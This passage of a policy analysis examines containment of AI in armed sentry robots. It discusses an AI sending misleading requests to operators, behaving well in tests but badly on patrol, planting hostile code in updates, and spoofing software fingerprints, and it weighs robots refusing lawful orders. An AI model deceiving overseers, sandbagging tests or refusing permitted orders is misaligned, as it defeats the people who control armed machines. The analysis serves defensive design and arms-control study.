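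Suppose the operator wrongly approves 1% of misleading requests. If the robot makes three a night, the chance of at least one wrong approval within 30 nights is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. Robots working as intended also raise false alarms, so three requests a night might not make anyone suspicious.

Vermeer and colleagues want people to monitor hazardous operations at crucial points. This helps only if those people have information that the robot doesn't control. A fixed camera by the gate, with its own cable to the guardhouse, would show the guards the cook from another angle. The camera would be cheap and would probably protect better against a deceptive AI than a longer authentication tag.

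The system that relays operators' orders to military robots may also contain an AI. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that OpenAI had partnered with two companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targets.

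Translating the commander's spoken orders is a narrow job, but it happens before all the checks on the control channel. If a translator turned "hold short of the gate" into "go to the gate", the guardhouse computer would encrypt and tag the wrong order, and the robot would accept it. The commander could read each translated order on a screen before sending it, but that would take up some of the time that speaking was meant to save.

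### Frozen aims

An AI that could edit itself might remove any limits its training had given it. Read-only storage and signature checks make that difficult, so this premise is probably the easiest of the four to defend for the depot robot. But blocking edits also preserves any bad aims the AI had when it was approved.

Testing may not reveal those aims. An AI that can tell a test from a real patrol could behave well in tests and badly on patrol, much like a vision model with a hidden trigger. The 3,000 clean trials would then show very little, because the calculation assumes that the robot behaves the same way on duty as in testing.

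Wiping the robot's memory every morning would make it hard for the AI to follow a plan that takes weeks, but it would not stop the three misleading requests a night. The same software in the same situation tends to make the same choice, so the AI can try again without remembering yesterday's attempt.

Freezing a robot's software does help investigators after the robot misbehaves. They can examine the stored software knowing that the AI has not rewritten it to hide the cause, and that every other robot is running an identical copy.

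### The robot already has the gun

A computer in a locked room with no network connection can do little physical harm unless a person acts on its suggestions or another machine carries out its commands. Isolation therefore contains an AI on such a computer fairly well, as long as the people around it are careful.

The depot robot doesn't need anyone's help to do harm, because it has a machine gun and works among guards, cooks and drivers. Vermeer and colleagues compare a compromised robot to an insider threat, meaning someone who already has access to the place they want to attack. Even if the first three premises were all true, the AI could turn the turret and kill someone without using an unknown path, deceiving the operator or changing its own code.

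For an armed robot, the argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. That premise is much easier to accept for an unarmed robot. A bomb-disposal robot could run somebody over or set off the bomb it was meant to defuse, but its crew already keeps people away.

### Ammunition, range and shared faults

An army can put a ceiling on the harm. If N robots share a fault, each carries A rounds and fires r rounds a second, and the guards need T seconds to stop each one, the robots can fire at most

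N × min(A, rT)

rounds. Suppose the depot robot carries 200 rounds and fires ten a second, and a guard needs a minute to reach the stop switch on the hull. In a minute the gun could fire 600 rounds, but it runs out after 20 seconds, before the guard arrives. A faster guard would make no difference unless they got there within those 20 seconds. If the army fitted a gun that fired once a second, the guard could stop it after 60 rounds.

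The next table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 such robots. It assumes that open links let an infection spread through the whole fleet, and that nobody stops a robot before its ammunition runs out.

| Where the fault starts | Robots without links | Robots with open links |
|---|---|---|
| In one robot, after delivery | 200 rounds from one robot | Up to 200,000 rounds from 1,000 robots |
| In software that all 1,000 share | Up to 200,000 rounds from 1,000 robots | Up to 200,000 rounds from 1,000 robots |

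Isolation reduces the harm by a factor of 1,000 if a fault starts in one robot, but it doesn't reduce the harm at all if every robot had the fault from the start. If an AI acquires bad aims in training, every robot has them, because each runs a copy of that AI. Without links, the copies can't arrange to act together, but they may not need to if the same date or kind of scene triggers them all.

Carrying 20 rounds instead of 200 would cut every figure in the table by a factor of ten, but it would also leave the robot with two seconds of fire in a real attack. An AI can't reprogram a short ammunition belt, so in that respect the belt is a better safeguard than anything in the software.

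How far a robot can drive and shoot limits whom it can endanger. At 3 metres per second, a robot with a four-hour battery can drive 43 km. If its gun is dangerous out to 1 km, it can threaten people across an area of about 6,100 km². A 20-minute battery cuts the driving distance to 3.6 km and the area to about 66 km². The robot could still drive a lap of a 2 km fence, but it would spend much of the night charging, and the army would need more robots to cover the same ground.

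Vermeer and colleagues suggest physical limits of this sort for civilian machines, such as making gardening robots slower and giving robots that lift elderly people a weaker grip. Such limits work for a gardening robot because it can be slow and still do its job, but a sentry robot can't do its job with too little ammunition or battery power.

None of these limits prevents the first shot, and at an ammunition depot the first shot could do the most damage. A separate lock in the gun's firing circuit could prevent it, provided that only a person can open the lock and that person can check the target. But such a lock is not part of isolation, since an army could also fit one to a fully connected robot.

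### The AI that made the software

So far, this section has covered a hostile AI inside the robot. The AI might instead run on a developer's internet-connected computer and write the robot's next update.

AI models can already write software that controls real machines. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone command platform that an AI wrote in full and that ran on a real drone in flight. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, a model from their employer, Anthropic, on a commercial robot dog. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model connected to the dog's sensors and wrote programs to steer and track it. It completed four tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. A team of Anthropic employees had taken 181 minutes to do the same tasks with help from an older Claude model, and another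 team had taken 361 minutes without that help.

Ilie and colleagues also report that the model could not get the robot dog to bring back a beach ball, because it was poor at correcting the dog's movements as the ball rolled. They didn't ask it to write the low-level software that moves the legs. These experiments used civilian machines and don't show how much military robot software AI now writes. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that AI increasingly writes or patches the software libraries that defence systems are built on. Its example, a supplier who uses AI coding tools to build a command-and-control system, is plausible but hypothetical.

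Suppose one of the depot robot's suppliers works this way, and a networked AI adds a harmful function to the route planner. A developer may sign the update without noticing, as with any supplier's Trojan horse. The robot would then run hostile code even though all three restrictions were still in force.

Human review is the obvious defence, and RAND's rule against AI creating controllers without direct human authorisation depends on it. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes drone software that AI tools wrote and the researchers reviewed in full. One researcher checked the safety-critical logic again before any flight with a real aircraft, and the team ran more than 1,000 automated tests.

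Reviewing an AI's code takes time. In the robot dog experiment, Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code and finished five tasks in about 12 minutes. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need more than five hours to check that code. An army in a hurry will be tempted to let a second AI do the reviewing. The second AI may catch many errors, but if it is a copy of the first, it could share the same aims.

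Reviewing code also doesn't protect the vision model, which a networked AI could corrupt through the training pictures, just as a human saboteur could.

The developers could work on disconnected computers too. But if they use an AI model there, somebody else trained it, probably in a large data centre, and the developers have to trust that training. Safeguards that depend less on where the code came from are more useful. A mathematical proof that the camera program can't reach the motors is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote the program, and so is a metal stop that keeps the turret from turning towards the barracks.

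AI can also influence which targets a robot receives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System was speeding up American targeting in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure doesn't show how many of those targets the software proposed. Many teams can also check targets at once, so they may have spent much longer than four minutes on each one.

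Maven has mainly used computer vision, an older and narrower technology than today's general models, so a hostile AI is not the likely danger there. But if a system like Maven proposes the wrong building and a person approves it, even a fully isolated drone that received the coordinates by cable will fly there.

### Narrow controllers and cloud-only models

An army could avoid some of these problems by keeping the most capable AI off the robot. A robot with one of RAND's narrow controllers needs no connection, and it has no general AI on board that could plan against anyone. Reviewing the controller would still be a problem, since a capable AI may have produced it.

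OpenAI described a different approach in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026 and titled with the current administration's name for the US defence department. The agreement covers classified systems, and OpenAI says its models will run only in the cloud, meaning in data centres, and not on "edge devices", which are computers at the place of use, such as the one inside a drone. It argues that the agreement therefore can't allow its models to power fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. The company also keeps control of its safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved.

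The claim about autonomous weapons is reasonable where jamming is likely, because a weapon that depends on a data centre fails when it loses its link. But if the link is reliable, it is technically possible for a model in a data centre to direct a distant weapon.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic, which had been in its own dispute with the Pentagon, rejected the distinction between cloud and edge because it is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Some drones of the kind used in Ukraine already carry a small vision model while other software runs in the cloud. A large model could plan the whole attack and leave only the last split-second judgment to the drone.

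The contract also seems weaker than the company's summary of it. OpenAI's red lines include a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract language forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says later changes in policy would not loosen the terms, but the dated reference to the directive in the published extract concerns testing. The full contract is not public (University of Oxford expert comment, 2026), so it may contain stronger wording elsewhere.

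If the AI model runs only in the cloud, the robot has to keep open the kind of link that isolation would remove, and a hostile AI in the data centre could direct every robot connected to it. But the operators can cut that link to take the robot out of the AI's control, which they can't do if the AI is on board.

| | Narrow controller | Cloud-only model | General model on board |
|---|---|---|---|
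| Does it need a connection? | No | Yes | No |
| Where does the most capable AI run? | In the workshop, if anywhere | In a data centre | On the robot |
| What happens when the link is cut? | The robot continues its narrow task | The AI loses the robot, and lost-link behaviour takes over | The AI keeps the robot |
| How many robots could one running AI direct? | None | All that are connected to it | One, though copies may act alike |

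### General models that fit on the robot

Both approaches get harder to maintain as general models become small enough to run on a robot. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released a robot model that works without a data network and turns camera pictures and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Parada (2025) reported in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* that the model scored between about 0.52 and 0.74 on nine tasks testing how well it handled new situations, compared with 0.6 to 0.75 for the company's larger model. Developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

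A successor followed in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says the new model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. On one such robot it succeeded 75.6% of the time, against 33.3% for the 2025 model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Only selected testers can use it. It still copes poorly with tasks unlike those in its training, and the company evaluated it mainly on stationary robots using their arms, which are very different from a tracked sentry robot.

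Google DeepMind recommends using the on-device model with simpler controllers that prevent collisions and a separate reasoning model that judges whether an action is safe in a broader sense. The company offers its own reasoning model through online services, so a robot with no network connection would have to carry a different one or lose this safety check.

TechSpot describes a demonstration by the company Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned an attack and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on drones. One drone then blew up an unarmed truck, with no person intervening during the attack. Scout AI ran the demonstration itself and the truck was parked, so the result doesn't show that the system would work in combat.

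OpenAI's cloud-only terms don't stop the US military from running general models offline, because the company also publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The military and its contractors have shown interest in using these models securely offline, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025).

Regulators who adopted RAND's idea of giving a robot too little computing power for a large AI model would therefore have to keep revising the limit. A model with 10 billion parameters can already fit in the memory of many laptops. An army might buy a robot with just enough computing power for its vision software, then find a few years later that a fairly general model fits on the same hardware and can be installed through the maintenance port in a single session.

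## Who can check the isolation, and who holds the control channel?

Anyone who opens the depot robot can count its cartridges and measure its battery, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it is isolated. It may have a wireless card that is switched off in software and that a single command would switch back on. It may also have code for online learning that is disabled by one setting. An inspector who watched the robot patrol for a week would notice neither.

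Gubrud and Altmann (2013) described this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remote-controlled ones. Turning a permitted weapon into a banned one could be as simple as changing a software setting. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that no such option existed, and expected armed forces to reject a search of their code as far too intrusive. Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors read the program and found nothing, the armed forces could load a different version after the inspection. Both points also apply to a hidden learning function or a dormant radio.

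### Inspecting the hardware

Inspectors can check fairly well what wireless hardware a robot contains, which is useful because software can't switch on a radio that isn't there. They could pick ten robots at random, take them apart and list every antenna and wireless chip. But a mechanic could plug a wireless card into the maintenance port the next day, and the army might keep other robots where inspectors don't see them. The radio permitted for receiving orders is also a problem, since software alone can change the frequency and message format of many modern radios.

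Nuclear inspectors have solved comparable problems with physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can do this for an AI system. Researchers are trying to determine what a neural network does from its internal parameters, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

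Secrecy limits hardware inspection too. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full extent of their military capabilities. Inspectors would therefore need a way to check a circuit board without learning how the weapon works. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that if states develop such methods in advance, checking AI treaties might be no harder than the nuclear inspections that have succeeded. But he mainly considers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and a robot is much easier to hide than a data centre.

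### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of searching for hidden functions. When an operator orders the weapon to fire, the control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record. A small device called a glass box, whose design is public, calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and stores it with the time of the command.

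The station then sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the gun fired. International inspectors collect the hashes from both boxes. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, they can ask for the full record of an attack and recalculate its hash. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack. If the command also came before the shot, and the station's hash reached the weapon, the station and the weapon were in contact around that time.

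Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks rather than every one. If 1% of an army's attacks were autonomous and each left a detectable gap in the records, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were autonomous, the chance would fall to 26%. Altmann would therefore also let inspectors investigate suspicious events, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

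The records could show that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person had thought about the target. They would not cover attacks by weapons that the army never registered, or show whether a robot had a second radio or had been learning on patrol. Gubrud and Altmann say that a leak of the stored codes would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but the time stamps would show how many attacks there had been and when.

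Jamming could also make a lawful attack look like an autonomous one, because the station's code may never reach a drone that loses its link just after the operator approves the attack. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send its data to the station before it strikes, but this also requires a working link. He says researchers still have to develop and test the scheme and study ways of cheating it.

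Gubrud and Altmann are nevertheless fairly confident in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should deter cheating, because a state would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Onboard guidance in Ukraine has since made some of those benefits less hypothetical. According to Altmann, a US commission on AI and national security took the opposite view and called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". That is a fair description of trying to find a hidden function in advance, but it seems too pessimistic about checking attacks afterwards.

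### Fingerprints of software

A hash can also serve as a fingerprint of the robot's software. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends that AI developers calculate a model's fingerprint straight after training, store it in several safe places and check regularly that the model still matches it. The report doesn't propose this for robots in the field, but the method could work there too.

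This method is the most useful of the three for enforcing a ban on self-modification. If the fingerprint of the depot robot's vision model is the same in March as it was in October, the robot hasn't changed that file. The inspector needs to see only the fingerprint, not the file. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the software is safe, because a hidden learning function that was there in October would still be there in March.

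Inspectors also have to know where the fingerprint came from. If they ask the robot to calculate it, software designed to deceive them can return the number they expect. They would need to read the memory chip with their own equipment, but the army might refuse because that equipment could also copy the program. Frequent updates are another problem, because an army that retrains its vision model every week produces 52 new fingerprints a year, and an outsider can't tell from them which updates contain a forbidden change.

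The army could promise to reveal the software years later, when it is obsolete, so that anyone could compare it with the stored fingerprints. Arms control researchers have considered similar delayed disclosures for decades. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union exchange sealed declarations of their conventional forces in Europe. A declaration such as "40 tanks" needs a long random number added before hashing. Otherwise, the other side could hash every likely number of tanks until one matched.

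| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspection | The robots inspected had no extra radio that day | Software functions, other robots, and parts that somebody adds later |
| Sealed attack records | A command came from a registered station before the shot, and nobody altered the record afterwards | Unregistered weapons, learning, extra radios, and whether the operator thought about the target |
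| Software fingerprints | The stored software hasn't changed since the last check | What the software does, and anything on a chip that nobody read |

An army's own inspectors could use all three methods with far less worry about secrecy. The Pentagon's directive requires that "relevant personnel" be able to audit weapon technology. This requirement helps a government check its own robots but does little to reassure a rival.

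### Pressure to make exceptions

A rival's doubts matter because an army may give up its own limits if it believes the other side has none. In an example with invented numbers, an army that drops its limits loses 3 points to extra accidents. An army that keeps them loses 10 points if the enemy has secretly dropped its own, and nothing otherwise. The army does better by keeping its limits only while it thinks the chance of cheating is below 30%. Better verification could keep that estimate below 30%, even if it couldn't rule out cheating.

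Secrecy pushes the estimate up, because foreign planners have to guess at what they can't read and have good reason to guess cautiously. The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, for example, isn't public. The newest public edition dates from 2018, NDTV reports.

Jamming gives commanders a more immediate reason to ask for an exception. If it stops all of a commander's isolated robots, the commander will want someone to allow them more freedom, probably the same day.

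Under paragraph 4.2 of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of four senior officials can ask for the waiver, and all four would otherwise take part in the reviews. The waiver doesn't cancel the directive's separate requirements for testing, cybersecurity and legal review. But the department doesn't define urgent military need in the directive, set an expiry date for waivers or promise to publish them.

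Little is public about the review, and even less about the waiver. Human Rights Watch collected the evidence in 2023. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, and according to a congressional report updated in November 2022, none was known to have been. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch called the waiver a loophole but cited no case of its use. If no weapon needed a review in those early years, none needed a waiver either, so the record is little evidence of how the department would behave in a serious war. The directive also doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

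A recent memo on defences against drones shows how urgency can loosen approvals without a waiver under Directive 3000.09. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these systems, but commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials should issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable. The memo also aims to cut the time for approving network connections and operation to days or weeks, whereas a supporter of isolation would often want permission to connect to be hard to get.

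### Whoever holds the key

Even if inspectors could prove that the depot robot was perfectly isolated, it would obey whoever held the key to its order radio. That person could send it to a polling station to keep voters out, and the robot would go because the order would pass every check on the control channel.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". His memo also says the use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution and civil liberties. These two demands conflict if someone high in the chain of command gives an unlawful order.

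Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have always needed people. Soldiers have to be persuaded to take part, and they may refuse or expect others to refuse. If robots that obey one leader replace enough of those soldiers, the leader no longer has to persuade soldiers. Robots needn't make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

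Forethought describes several ways in which a small group could gain control of robots that an army already has. A leader could have them designed to obey his or her orders above all others. A developer could give them a secret loyalty that stays hidden during testing. An attacker could also hack many of them at once. Isolation makes hacking much harder and somewhat limits the danger of a secret loyalty, because the developer can't easily send a signal to a robot with no network connection. It doesn't protect against a leader who already controls the control channel, and may even make that danger worse, since other officers without the key can't order the robots to stop.

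The argument assumes AI far more capable than today's and widespread use of fully autonomous military robots. It also gives little weight to the people who must still charge, load and repair the machines. A thousand robots like the one at the depot would need a large crew, who could refuse to work. But a robot with a four-hour battery might hold a television station long enough to matter before it needed recharging. The danger therefore depends more on how many people have to cooperate before the robots can move and shoot than on how clever the robots are.

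The Pentagon's plans could affect that number. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robots across the armed forces. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it should take about a year to create. Each service will also set up its own command under the plan (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Whether a single command for robots also means a single key will depend on technical decisions about who can send orders to which machines, and the command's designers could settle those before it opens.

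### More than one key

With two-person authorisation, the robot unlocks its gun only if two people approve, each with a separate key. Designers can extend this to require any number of approvals from a larger group. The table assumes that each officer has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 90% chance of being reachable in time for a lawful one, and that the officers decide independently.

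| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful order goes through | Chance that a lawful order gets its approvals in time |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two officers | 1% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97% |
| Any two of ten | 26% | over 99.9% |

Requiring approval from any two people in a group of ten protects less well than requiring it from one particular officer, because the leader can ask all ten and needs only two to agree. The figures also assume that the key holders decide independently. A leader who appoints them can choose loyal ones, so at least one key should belong to someone the leader can't dismiss.

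Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for larger changes of objective, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders. A court could rule on an order to move 200 robots into the capital, since a commander would seldom need to give such an order within seconds, but it couldn't rule on every shot at the depot fence.

Divided command puts each officer in charge of a small group of robots. If 100 officers each hold the key to ten robots, and each has a 10% chance of joining a coup, the plotters can expect to control about 100 of the 1,000 robots. If one officer holds the key to the whole fleet, the plotters have a 10% chance of getting all 1,000 and otherwise get none. The average is the same, but under divided command about 900 robots would normally remain outside the plotters' control. A coup may still succeed with the other 100, since small forces have sometimes succeeded. Divided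 command also fails if one office can replace everybody's keys or sign new software for every robot, because that office then controls the fleet.

Logs that a commander can't erase make it easier to hold people responsible. The robot can include a hash of each entry in the next one, so that deleting an order leaves a detectable break. An inspector outside the chain of command can also keep copies. A log may deter the junior officers whose names would appear in it, but it does less to deter a leader who expects to control the courts soon. Forethought would like AI systems to alert independent parties as soon as somebody asks for help with a coup, but an isolated robot can reach them only through the commander's channel.

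Suppliers might act as another check. Forethought argues that a government can't change the terms of a contract on its own, so an AI company could forbid some uses in writing. The government could still look for another supplier, though, and the dispute over Anthropic's contract shows how weak the protection may be. According to AP, the company wanted an assurance that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth insisted on being allowed every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, and Anthropic sued.

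### Robots that refuse

Forethought's most ambitious remedy is to give robots some of a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Developers would train military AI to follow the law and reject unlawful orders, even when a leader insisted they were legal. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

The main objection to a machine that can refuse orders is that it is harder to control. It would have to understand laws and political events, so it would need the kind of general AI that RAND wants to keep out of robots. The same ability would let a badly trained AI reject lawful orders while giving convincing legal reasons. Isolation makes the machine's judgment worse, because without a network connection it can't find out whether a court has ruled on the order or who won the election.

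Even a well-trained robot would refuse many lawful orders. If it refuses 1% of lawful orders, and one order in 10,000 is unlawful, it will refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one. Crews in combat would soon demand an override, and a commander who controlled the override could use it in a coup. An enemy might also cause refusals on purpose. If a robot is forbidden to fire inside its own country, false satellite signals that make it calculate that it is there would stop it from firing.

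Forethought acknowledges that people may not trust machines with such decisions, and that leaders could use AI to write justifications the robots would accept. It also finds no safe answer to who should interpret an unclear law. If robots follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people gain too much power. If robots always follow a committee's rulings, the committee itself could stage a coup. If they rely on their own reading, they might act on a loophole nobody foresaw.

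Designers can reduce the loss of control by letting a robot refuse orders to attack but not orders to stop. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network, so it would work even if the AI objected to the order. Several people in different institutions could each hold a key that stops the robots, while firing would still need approval from more than one person. The military drawback is the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If five people hold keys, and each has a 2% chance per year of misusing theirs or losing it to the enemy, the chance that somebody wrongly shuts the robots down is nearly 10% per year.

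A fixed limit would prevent much of what the depot robot would otherwise have to refuse, without requiring it to make a legal judgment or recognize a coup. Its gun could stay locked unless it detected a short-range beacon buried at the depot, and moving the beacon could require keys from both the army and a civilian authority. If somebody sent the robot to a polling station, it couldn't fire, although it could still block the door.
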